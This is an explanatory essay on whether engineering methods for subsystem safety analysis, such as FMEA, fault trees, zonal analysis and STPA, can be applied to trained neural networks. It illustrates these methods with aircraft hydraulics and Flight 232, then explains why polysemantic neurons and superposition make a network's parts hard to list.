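# Subsystem safety analysis: physical locality and distributed representations in trained neural networks

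## What a subsystem-by-subsystem safety analysis requires

Subsystem safety analysis is the study of a large machine's dangers one part at a time, and then of the connections between the parts. Engineers use it on aircraft, weapons, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and researchers have recently proposed using it on large AI systems. The core of such a system is a trained neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. An automatic procedure sets these values, and nobody designed them piece by piece. Much of the analysis depends on being able to divide a system into parts, as an aircraft can be divided into engines, wings and brakes. It is far less clear to what extent a trained network can be divided into comparable parts.

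A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for American military equipment, distinguishes a hazard from a mishap, which is the harmful event itself. For example, petrol vapour in a closed room is a hazard that can lead to a mishap if it explodes. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. A hazard can exist even when nothing is broken. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) gives a runaway chemical reaction as an example of a hazardous state and argues that a growing number of losses come from parts that all work as intended but interact badly.

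A subsystem is a part of a system that engineers analyse on its own, within a stated boundary. An interface is a connection through which one subsystem can affect another, such as a fuel line, a data cable, a shared power supply or a pilot's hand on a lever. The Department of Defense requires analysts to look for hazards at interfaces, including human ones, and lists hazard analysis of a subsystem and of the whole system as separate tasks.

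The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases spread after disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In Britain, the nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors guidance on judging safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence publishes its own guidance on its ASEMS website. Where a subsystem has its own safety case, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) tells projects to reconcile it with the case for the whole system, partly to show that somebody has dealt with the interfaces. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes one way to record the link, in which engineers argue that system A operates safely given a stated condition of system B, so the claim about A depends on the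 assumption about B.

Proposals for AI follow the same pattern. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which covers the most capable general-purpose systems, divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases in established industries can include analyses of single components as well as of the whole system. AI developers can do the same only if their systems have components that can be analyzed individually.

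### Why engineers divide a machine

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, describes the usual method as breaking the system into pieces, examining each piece in isolation and combining the results. An aircraft has functional pieces (propulsion, navigation, braking, control of the cabin environment) and physical ones (fuselage, engines, wings), and the engineer assumes a direct and known mapping between the two sets. For some properties the method is trivially correct. The weight of the aircraft, for example, is the sum of the weights of its pieces.

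Safety is harder to analyze part by part than weight because it depends on how the parts affect each other. Dividing the analysis is still attractive because analyzing the whole system at once is hopeless. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the difference with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 positions. A burglar who must find the whole combination at once faces 100 to the power of 10 settings and will try about half of them, or 50 billion billion, before the safe opens. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct position, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries. The saving depends entirely on each dial staying in place while the burglar sets the next. If turning one dial shifted the others, the clicks would be nearly useless.

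No real machine is as easy to analyze as the faulty safe, so regulators ask for both kinds of study. An earlier version of the American rule for large aircraft, reproduced in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, required designers to consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems". The Federal Aviation Administration has since amended its requirements for such assessments to make them more comprehensive and consistent, according to FAA (2024).

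### Simon's building

Herbert Simon gave the standard account of why a system can be studied in parts even when the parts are not quite independent. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly, but not negligibly, between subsystems. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well, though not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within each room reach about the same temperature in a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

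A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, arranged in a row as A1, A2, B1, B2. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per degree of difference, and through the single wall between A2 and B1 at a rate of 0.01 per degree. A1's temperature therefore changes at the rate (A2 − A1), and A2's at the rate (A1 − A2) + 0.01 × (B1 − A2), where each label stands for that cubicle's temperature. The rates for room B are symmetric, with B2 corresponding to A1 and B1 to A2.

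Subtract the second rate from the first, leave out the small term, and the difference between A1 and A2 shrinks at twice its own size per unit of time. Its time constant, the time in which it falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value, is therefore about 0.5. The average of a room changes only through the wall, so the difference between the two room averages shrinks at about 0.01 of its size per unit of time, which makes a time constant of about 100. With starting temperatures of 24, 16, 14 and 6 degrees the building behaves like this:

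| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| 300 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

Suppose an engineer studies room A alone and treats the wall as a perfect insulator. She predicts that both cubicles settle at 20 degrees. Her prediction is accurate to within 0.2 degrees at time 2, even though she knows nothing about room B, but it is off by more than three degrees at time 100. The thickness of the wall determines how long her separate analysis stays accurate.

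Simon states the general result in two propositions. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on the others only in an aggregate way. The second proposition matters as much as the first, because it means the engineer can forecast room A accurately over days with one thermometer per room, without knowing the temperature of each cubicle in room B.

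The benefit depends entirely on the gap between the partitions' rate of 1 and the wall's rate of 0.01. If we replace the wall with another flimsy partition, so that heat crosses it at a rate of 1 too, the slowest temperature difference in the building fades with a time constant of about 1.7. At time 2, the forecast of 20 degrees is already wrong by more than three degrees on average, and the two cubicles of room A have not yet reached the same temperature. Room B now affects room A before room A has settled, so the rooms are no longer useful units of analysis, even though they are still separate on the building's plan.

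### Four requirements

The following conditions must hold before engineers can use this method on a machine. The arrangement is this reference's own, though earlier versions of each condition appear in Simon and in the safety literature.

1. Analysts can list the parts.
2. They can list the interfaces completely.
3. They can bound the effect of one failed part.
4. A change to one part leaves the analysis of the others valid.

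In Simon's building, the parts are rooms, which interact only through their walls. For a real machine, analysts usually take the list of parts from the drawings. Each part must behave the same way on the test bench as it does in the machine, which Leveson and Thomas identify as one of the method's assumptions. They say the method also assumes that analysts can examine interactions pair by pair and that no feedback loops or other indirect influences run between the parts. They judge that these assumptions were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems of the past, but hold much less well for machines full of software.

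The hard part of listing interfaces is making the list complete, since an analyst can check every connection on it and still miss the one that causes trouble. Leveson and Thomas describe an example from the car ferries of Washington State, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as intended, but nobody had listed a ship's motion as an interface to a car's security system. When the ferry moved, the device disabled the rental cars on deck, and they blocked everyone else until enough tow trucks arrived.

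Bounding a failure means setting a limit on its effects elsewhere. Suppose both rooms of the small building start at the same temperature, and a jammed heater makes room A ten degrees hotter. The wall passes so little heat that room B warms by at most 0.05 of a degree per unit of time, so a caretaker who reacts within ten units keeps its rise below half a degree. Engineers do this kind of analysis part by part in a failure modes and effects analysis, and they use zonal analysis to check which parts share a compartment. The limit holds only if the other parts do not fail for the same reason. FAA definitions therefore treat several malfunctions as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent.

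The requirement about change is the easiest to forget because it concerns the future of the analysis. If a builder removes the partition inside room A, the temperature in that room evens out faster, but room B still receives heat through the same wall from a room with the same average temperature, so its analysis barely changes. If the builder drills through the wall between the rooms, both analyses need redoing. An engineer who cannot tell partitions from walls has to redo both analyses after every repair. According to Leveson, accidents usually follow some change in a system or its surroundings, and changes to a finished complex design are very likely to introduce new problems.

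These requirements are matters of degree. A wall with a leakage of 0.01 is good enough for an hour's forecast but useless for a month's, so analysts have to measure the leakage and state how much is acceptable for the claim being made.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers, each made of many simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero. Under this rule, a unit with weights of 2 and −4 turns inputs of 3 and 1 into a sum of 2 and an activation of 2, and inputs of 1 and 1 into a sum of −2 and an activation of 0. A layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers.

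Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error and adjusting many weights slightly to reduce that error. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next. Developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, to alter a particular behaviour. Of the four requirements, the one about change therefore largely concerns fine-tuning. Researchers can study the question about failed parts through ablation, in which they remove or overwrite one part of the network's computation and record what changes.

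Most current language models are transformers, a design in which the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + layer's output

Each layer in a transformer can affect every later layer through the residual stream, without any layer in between having to pass the signal on. In a transformer with 80 layers, this gives 3,160 pairs of layers in which the earlier one can directly affect the later one. The equivalent on an aircraft would be running every pipe and cable through one duct with an opening into each compartment.

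Trained networks also tend to use distributed representations, in which each property of the input is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many properties. Sometimes a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Selecting a few units therefore does not generally isolate a function.

### Nearness on the chip

An ordinary hazard analysis relies heavily on physical distance to judge what a failure could affect. A leak wets what is below it, and a fire heats what is next to it. Simon observed that in most biological and physical systems, parts that interact intensely are close together in space. He named nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions, because both allow strong and specific interactions over great distances.

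Where a weight sits in a neural network's weight file doesn't show which computations affect each other. The file stores large tables of numbers row by row, so in a table with 4,096 columns, two weights that multiply the same input can sit 4,096 places apart, while adjacent weights multiply different inputs. The order is also arbitrary. An engineer can renumber the units inside a layer, and if she rearranges the weights leading into and out of them to match, the network computes exactly the same function.

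The physical location of a computation on a chip is also a poor guide to which subsystem it belongs to. A processor fetches weights from memory in blocks and reuses the same circuits for successive layers, so two unrelated computations may run in the same place moments apart. When a network is too large for one chip, engineers divide it mainly to make it fit and run fast. The order of the layers does give some information, because within a single pass a later layer cannot influence an earlier one. This rules out half of the conceivable connections between layers, but an earlier layer may still influence any later one.

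A network may still have subsystems. Simon proposed defining them by the strength of interaction, and treated location as a common clue but not a necessary one. In his table of heat flows, he identified rooms by grouping the cubicles that exchange the most heat. In principle, someone could group a network's units in the same way, by their effects on each other.

Simon's reason for expecting such groups applies poorly to trained networks. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other builds without subassemblies and has to start again whenever he is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, the second needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concluded that complex things that grow out of simpler ones will mostly have subassemblies, because the rest rarely get finished. But a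 network has all its units from the first training step, and an interruption loses no progress because the weights keep their values. Subassemblies may still form for some other reason.

Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch raised a further difficulty, which also applies to Simon's own examples. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, he called the hope of near-decomposability "a little optimistic" because the connections cutting across subsystems are nonlinear and so hard to predict in general. Heat flow in Simon's building is linear. A wall that passes 0.01 per degree does so at every temperature, so one measurement is enough. The small unit with weights of 2 and −4 is nonlinear. At inputs of 1 and 1, raising the first input by 0.5 leaves the activation at 0, so the connection appears to have no effect. At inputs of 3 and 1, the same increase raises the activation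 from 2 to 3. An analyst who tested only the first case would leave a working connection off the list of interfaces.

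## Dividing a physical system and checking that the divisions hold

Aircraft and ships also have connections that have no effect most of the time. ASEMS's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* mentions an electrical junction box mounted below a water pipe. The two don't affect each other until the pipe leaks, so a test before then would suggest that they are unrelated. An engineer can still find the connection by noticing that the pipe is above the box. Engineers usually draw boundaries first, then study the failures and hazards inside each subsystem, then study the interfaces and the whole machine, and then combine the failures in a calculation. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so engineers finish by looking for ways that assumption could be false.

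### Drawing the boundaries

A hypothetical airliner has three hydraulic systems. Each has a fluid tank, a pump and pipes, and any one system has enough power to move the surfaces that steer the aircraft.

Before dividing an aircraft, analysts list what the whole aircraft must do and judge how bad it would be to lose each function. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance for large aircraft, grades these losses from no safety effect to catastrophic, which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. Losing all steering in flight would be catastrophic. The analysts then write down each system's functions, boundaries, interfaces and parts.

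Physical parts make this step easy. The FAA defines equipment as a physical object that people can install and remove. If two teams disagree about whether a valve belongs to the hydraulics or the brakes, they can look at which pipes run into it. A boundary usually follows a surface, such as the wall of a tank, and the interfaces are where something passes through it. The interfaces of hydraulic system 1 in the invented airliner include a drive shaft from an engine, an electrical supply for its valves and a rod to each steering surface. They also include the clamps that hold its pipes to the frame, because the clamps can carry vibration and heat between systems even though nobody designed them to.

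### Failing one part at a time

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take the parts inside a boundary one by one and suppose that each fails in every way it can. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) gives a checklist of failures to try on each part. It includes operating too early, not starting on time, working intermittently, not stopping, and losing some or all of the output. The analyst records what each failure does to the part itself, to the next larger assembly and to the whole machine. Three invented rows for hydraulic system 1 might look like this:

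| Part and failure | Effect on the part | Effect on system 1 | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump loses its output | No flow | Pressure falls to zero | Systems 2 and 3 keep steering |
| Relief valve stays open | Fluid runs back to the tank | Pressure stays low | Systems 2 and 3 make up the difference |
| Gauge sticks at "normal" | False reading | None | Crew would miss a later loss of pressure |

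The analyst considers each failure on its own, which keeps the work manageable. A system with 1,000 parts that can each fail in six ways needs 6,000 rows, whereas covering every pair of failures would take about 18 million. The stuck gauge is an exception because nobody would notice it, so the analyst must also consider what a second failure would do while the gauge is stuck.

FMEAs can be nested. If the pump is a replaceable unit, its maker can run a separate FMEA on its internal parts, and the faults this reveals at the pump's outlet become the pump's failure modes in the table above. An engineer working on the hydraulic system then needs only a few facts about the pump and doesn't have to examine its insides, much as Simon's engineer needs only one thermometer per room.

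The analyst fills in the effects columns by following the pipes and considering what is close to them. Distance lets her leave out many effects. For example, she writes no row for the effect of a leaking rudder pipe on the cockpit windows, because the fluid cannot reach them.

FMEA has limitations even for hardware, and the 1980 procedure does not apply to software. The FAA notes that analysts typically identify only a component's dominant failure modes and may miss, for instance, an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch it. The FAA also accepts that nobody can analyse every element of a modern microcircuit. Analysts instead treat the chip as a box, list the ways its outputs can go wrong, and compensate with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of the box leads to the accident under study. An engineer who cannot analyse the inside of a neural network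 can do the same, but this gives no information about the network's parts.

### Hazards inside a subsystem and between subsystems

An FMEA starts from a fault in a part, but some hazards arise when no part is broken. The Department of Defense's safety standard therefore includes a broader study of each subsystem, Task 204. Contractors must look for timing errors, design errors, declining performance and functions that start unintentionally. They must also treat the human operator as a component with inputs and outputs, so the analysis covers a mechanic who fills the hydraulic tank with the wrong fluid as well as the pump. Finally, contractors check whether their own safety measures have created new hazards.

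Task 205 covers the integrated machine. The contractor considers independent, dependent, and common-cause failures, failures of safety devices, and interactions between subsystems that could create a hazard. For example, if a pipe in hydraulic system 1 leaks, the subsystem loses pressure. An analyst considering the whole aircraft also has to ask where the fluid goes, because it could cause a fire if the pipe passes over hot brakes. She could find this hazard by looking at the wheel bay, but might miss it if she studied only the hydraulic and brake diagrams.

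Locality also reduces the work. Thirty subsystems make 435 pairs, but most pairs share no pipe, wire or compartment and need only a brief check. The FAA accepts that separate system assessments will often be enough if the interfaces are "relatively few and simple". Where relationships between systems are complex, it recommends starting from the functions of the whole aircraft and working down. It also warns that individually minor or major failure conditions can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

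Both military tasks require an update after design changes. If a designer moves the leaking pipe away from the brakes, she can see from the layout which other systems it now passes, and the analysts can mostly limit their new work to those systems.

### Combining failures in a fault tree

A fault tree works in the opposite direction to an FMEA: the analyst starts with the event to avoid, here the loss of all three hydraulic systems, and works down to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins alternatives. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, she can add them if they are small. A minimal cut set is a group of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed.

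Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hydraulic system fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, in an hour of flight. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing all three in that hour is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

The FAA's guideline for a catastrophic condition is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the design appears to beat it by a factor of a thousand. Now add a single event, also invented, that cuts all three systems at once with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour. It enters the tree through an OR gate:

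10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁸

The risk is now ten thousand times higher and exceeds the guideline by a factor of ten. Making each hydraulic system ten times more reliable would reduce the first term to 10⁻¹⁵ but leave the total almost unchanged. Adding a fourth hydraulic system would help just as little if the same event cut it too.

This event accounts for almost every case in which the aircraft loses all three systems, but an engineer who studied system 1 alone would have little reason to worry about it, since it accounts for only one in 10,000 of that system's failures. Someone has to look for it deliberately, because flying experience wouldn't reveal it soon. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer the event about once in 33 years.

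The FAA does not accept a design on the basis of a low failure probability alone. In one of its worked examples, two failures have a combined probability of one in a billion on a flight of two and a half hours. The pair still breaks the rules because one of the failures is hidden and mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is already present can reach 4 in 1,000, above the limit of 1 in 1,000. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, which would rule out the invented airliner regardless of the calculated probability.

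In an aircraft, multiplying the three probabilities is justified largely because the pumps are in different places and draw power from different sources, and the pipes follow different routes. If two of the routes meet, the multiplication is no longer justified, even though the fault tree is unchanged.

### Checking that failures are independent

Zonal safety analysis is one of three studies that aviation analysts use to test independence. They go through the aircraft compartment by compartment, examining the items in each one regardless of which system they belong to. According to ASEMS, the aim is to consider functionally unrelated systems that are close together and to trace how a hazard could spread to the next compartment. A hazard's location can also hinder its repair. For example, a steam leak can keep the operator away from the valve that would stop it, so designers need to provide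 a remote control that the steam cannot reach.

*On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) describes problems that such studies found during the design of military aircraft at the Swedish manufacturer Saab. Hydraulic pipes meant to back each other up ran through the same clamping point. Batteries sat so close to a fuel tank that overheating could have caused an explosion. Coolant pipes ran through fuel tanks, where a leak could have stopped the engine. Saab used to inspect finished prototypes, which were too cramped to see into and expensive to correct. It now starts by inspecting the computer model of the layout. The analysts once treated the entire aircraft as one zone, because wires in two different compartments may be separated only by a wall.

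A particular risk analysis starts with an event outside the systems, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or fragments from a spinning machine, and traces the damage it causes. Designers mostly respond with backups and physical separation, but these have limits. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, a joint report by the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian authorities, gives several reasons. The airframe may not have room to separate two systems fully. Moving a pipe away from one danger can bring it within reach of another. On some aircraft, a fragment from one engine can hit another engine wherever the pipes are. In these cases, regulators accept all practical precautions and an agreed justification of the remaining risk.

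Common mode analysis looks for shared causes of every kind, including those with no location. At Saab, analysts list the AND gates in the fault tree and check each one against shared power, software, materials, manufacturers and wiring routes. One gate depended on the assumption that no single failure could stop both the manual and the automatic activation of an emergency battery. The analysts found two circuit breakers of the same technology from the same manufacturer, but accepted the design because the supplier had accounted for manufacturing defects and the failure rates met the requirements. As published, this argument is weak, because analysts cannot infer from one breaker's failure rate how often a bad batch would make both fail together.

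Distance offers much less protection against mistakes in the design. The Certification Management Team reports that industry uses four kinds of independence, which concern the development process, the separate development of items, the functions and physical separation. It notes that physical separation generally has nothing to do with errors in requirements, design or implementation. Two computers at opposite ends of an aircraft will make the same mistake at the same moment if they run the same faulty program on the same inputs. Protection must come from differences in design or from monitors that catch the bad output. The authorities allow such errors into a fault tree only as qualitative entries without probabilities, and they call the assessment inherently subjective.

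### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all three of the hydraulic systems that powered its flight controls while cruising. *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a summary by the American accident investigators (NTSB), attributes the loss to part of the fan in the tail engine breaking up and throwing out fragments with great force. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* records that the crew saw the gauges for hydraulic pressure and fluid quantity at zero. They kept minimal control by running the remaining engines at different power, and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed during the landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died.

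All three systems ran into the tail, where they moved control surfaces close to a large spinning disk, although they would have looked reassuring in a fault tree. As in the invented example, a single event affected all of them, but here the fragments needed a physical path from the disk to the pipes.

The official finding of cause centred on United's inspections, which had missed a fatigue crack in the disk. In *case study united airlines 232*, the pilot and writer James Albright argues that this gets the cause wrong. He says poor maintenance let the engine fail, but the certification philosophy of the time allowed an engine failure to disable the hydraulics. Albright's point is more useful for dividing a machine into subsystems, though the investigators also noted that the debris exceeded the protection built into the hydraulic design. The FAA still deals with bursting engine rotors under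 separate engine rules, outside the general requirement on failure probabilities.

So locality can create a hazard as well as confine one. The hydraulic systems failed together because they were near the same engine, but an analyst can see that nearness on a drawing. She can mark the plane in which the disk spins, allow for some spread, and list every pipe and cable that crosses it. She can also use the layout to decide where to put a remedy. After the accident, McDonnell Douglas added a valve to one of the hydraulic systems. The valve closes when fluid drains away, so a break in the tail no longer empties the forward part of that system.

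### Separation for software

An analyst cannot separate two programs on the same processor by physical location because they share circuits and memory, as the layers of a neural network do. Engineers therefore build barriers between the programs and use the hardware to enforce them. The FAA lists partitioning, alongside separation and isolation, among the techniques for containing failures.

Aircraft computers partition both memory and time. With memory partitioning, each program has its own range of addresses, and the processor blocks any attempt to write outside it. Time partitioning gives each program a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. In a hypothetical 100-millisecond schedule, the flight warnings might get 50 milliseconds, the displays 30 and the maintenance log 20. If the maintenance program gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system interrupts it after its 20 milliseconds,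 so the warnings still run on time. Programs exchange data only through channels that engineers have declared in advance. Ideally, each program behaves as if it had its own computer, with its own wires to the others. The list of interfaces is then short again, because the engineers have closed every other route.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls the goal freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in one element can cause a failure in another that would violate a safety requirement. The standard groups the ways software elements can interfere with each other into three categories: memory, timing and execution, and the exchange of information. Developers have a strong incentive to provide this separation, because if they can't show that an entertainment program cannot disturb the brake program on the same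 processor, they have to develop the entertainment program to the brake program's much stricter requirements.

Programs in separate partitions can still interfere with each other or fail together. All the programs on a processor depend on its power supply and operating system, and they may slow each other down by competing for the same memory hardware. If three partitions contain identical copies of a faulty program, all three copies will fail on the same input. Partitioning also requires that someone can state which memory and time slots belong to each function. An engineer can protect other programs from a neural network by giving the network its own partition, but this does not separate the behaviours inside the network, which share its weights.

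A partition also does not stop a wrong message that arrives through a permitted channel in the correct format. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. According to the investigators' most likely explanation, the jolt of the legs unfolding briefly triggered the touchdown sensors while the craft was still high above the surface. The software stored the signal, treated it as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The systems engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, but the written software requirements did not describe them.

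### Leveson's objection

The lander is one of Leveson's standard examples of working parts that interact badly. The legs unfolded as designed, the sensors responded to movement as such sensors do, and the software met its written requirements. Leveson argues that decomposition misses such accidents because each part passes its own tests. She expects more of them as software takes over functions from mechanical parts. Software does not wear out, but it follows its instructions even in situations its designers never considered. It can also connect any two components without a physical link for an analyst to trace.

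Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Leveson and Thomas set it out in four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between parts of the system. Next, they ask whether each command would be dangerous if it were missing when needed, given when it should not be, given too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they look for scenarios that would produce each dangerous case, including scenarios in which nothing has failed.

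Leveson and Thomas apply the method to an aircraft's automatic brakes. A missing brake command is dangerous while the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing. The brake controller might not send the command because it registers that the aircraft has already stopped. This could happen even with every component working properly, if the wheel speed reading drops to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is operating. On the Mars lander, the dangerous command would be an engine shutdown before landing, and the analyst would have to ask which signals could trigger it.

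Engineers who favour decomposition can reply that their rules already cover this. Task 205 explicitly includes system interactions, and the FAA's process starts with the functions of the whole aircraft before anyone considers a component. The first entry on the 1980 FMEA checklist is "premature operation", which fits a touchdown signal in mid-air. On this view, the lander was a case of decomposition done badly. The reply is fair, but telling analysts to look for interactions does not give them a method for finding them. An FMEA takes the analyst through the parts one at a time and offers much less help with signals that become dangerous only in the part that receives them.

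Another defence is that STPA produces scenarios and safety requirements but no probabilities, so an analyst who has to compare a design with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour still needs a fault tree. Leveson considers such figures misleading for software and design errors, and the authorities partly agree. The Certification Management Team keeps numbers for development errors out of fault trees, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. A figure of 10⁻¹² for losing all three hydraulic systems therefore covers random failures but leaves out some of the most plausible causes.

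Defenders can also cite the FAA, which has kept probability values that date from the Concorde programme because, it says, the level of safety achieved in service remains acceptable. That record is good evidence for the aircraft it covers but weaker evidence for machines with far more software. A working group advising the FAA worried in 1998 that the established techniques might not adequately cover highly integrated systems, and the regulator and manufacturers added further checks on the development process. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more. But they are leading advocates of STPA and so not neutral judges, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

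Despite the dispute, FMEA and STPA both require the analyst to divide the system into parts. An STPA analyst does not need to rely on physical distance, but she still has to identify the controllers and the things they control, and list the commands and signals that pass between them. For the brakes, she can take these from the specification. A trained neural network has no such specification of its internals, so switching from FMEA to STPA does not remove the need to find the parts.

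## Listing the parts of a trained network

The pump in the invented airliner got its own row in the FMEA because everyone would agree that it was a part. A trained network has no agreed list of parts. An analyst filling in the parts column needs units that she can list completely, and a colleague who repeats her work should get the same list. Researchers have proposed using neurons, attention heads, directions in the activations, entries in a learned dictionary of features, and components of the weights as units.

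### Neurons and attention heads

Neurons, the units that make up a layer, are the easiest parts to list. The network's design fixes their number, so every analyst will count the same ones, and anyone can make one fail by setting its activation to zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage training to align features with single neurons. Some neurons do match a feature closely, such as those that respond to curves in the image classifier InceptionV1.

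Elhage and colleagues judge that neurons responding to a single feature are rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A hypothetical neuron might respond to legal citations, Korean text and closing brackets. Its row in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would need an entry for each feature, and the analyst could never be sure that the list was complete.

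Attention heads are larger units than neurons. A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has several heads running in parallel, and each head computes how much the current token draws on every earlier one. Heads are as easy to count as neurons, and researchers have matched some to a recognisable job. For example, a "previous token head" draws mainly on the token before the current one.

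A list of attention heads can mislead because several heads may share one job. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model with four layers of six heads each. One head in the second layer fits the description of a previous-token head, but other heads in that layer also attend heavily to recent tokens. The researchers traced this behaviour to a pair of components in the layer's weights that spans the heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had shown it. An analyst who had listed the most obvious head as the part responsible would have wrongly predicted the effect of that head failing.

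### Distributed representations

In their chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted the general pattern with a local code, which has one unit for each thing. Three on-off units can distinguish eight objects if each object has its own pattern over all three, whereas a local code needs eight units. But if one of the three units fails, the eight objects merge into four indistinguishable pairs.

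If functions don't correspond to neurons, they may still correspond to directions in the space of activations. In some collections of word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty each have a direction. A direction can represent a feature however many neurons the feature involves. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and no drawing shows which ones the network uses. A researcher can find the gender direction by comparing "man" with "woman", but only because she already had gender in mind. She can add that direction to the table, but she still doesn't know how many rows are missing.

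Some polysemantic neurons are only a minor obstacle to listing a network's parts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic, but the two directions are at right angles. The analyst can therefore rotate her axes by 45 degrees to give each feature its own axis, and list the two features as separate parts. This does not work under superposition, because no rotation can give each of three features its own axis in a layer of two neurons.

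### How superposition arises

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition in very small networks. They generated artificial inputs, each a list x of feature values. Every feature was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix of weights W squeezed the list into a layer with fewer neurons than there were features, and the same matrix, transposed, expanded it again:

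output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training adjusted W and b to make the output match x.

Each column of W is the direction the layer uses for one feature. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two such directions, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For directions of length one, the dot product is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The dot product of a feature's direction with itself carries that feature's signal, while a nonzero dot product with another feature's direction causes interference, making the other feature appear slightly active when it isn't.

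Without the ReLU, the layer never represented more features than it had neurons. With the ReLU, it still represented only the most important features, at right angles to each other, when features were often active. As features became active less often, it began to represent more of them, at other angles.

Features that are rarely active can share neurons effectively because features interfere most harmfully when they are active together. If five features are each active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of each other, exactly one is active on about 20 per cent of inputs, and two or more are active on only 2.3 per cent. A layer with two neurons can then represent all five features with occasional confusion, instead of ignoring three of them. If each feature were active on half of inputs, two or more would be active together on 81 per cent.

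### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network for this case and found that the five directions formed a regular pentagon. In a simplified version, all five vectors have length one, they are 72 degrees apart, and feature 1 lies along the axis of the first neuron. The dot product is 0.309 between neighbouring features and −0.809 between features two steps apart. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and a bias of −0.309 cancels the positive interference. If a single feature is active at strength 1, the output is 0.69 for that feature and zero for the rest. The trained network's vectors are slightly longer, which makes up for the lost strength.

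The arrangement can give a wrong output even when both neurons work. If features 1 and 3 are active together, their directions partly cancel, and their sum points towards feature 2. The output then shows feature 2 at 0.31, although it is absent, and does not show features 1 or 3. This resembles the accidents Leveson describes, in which every part works as intended.

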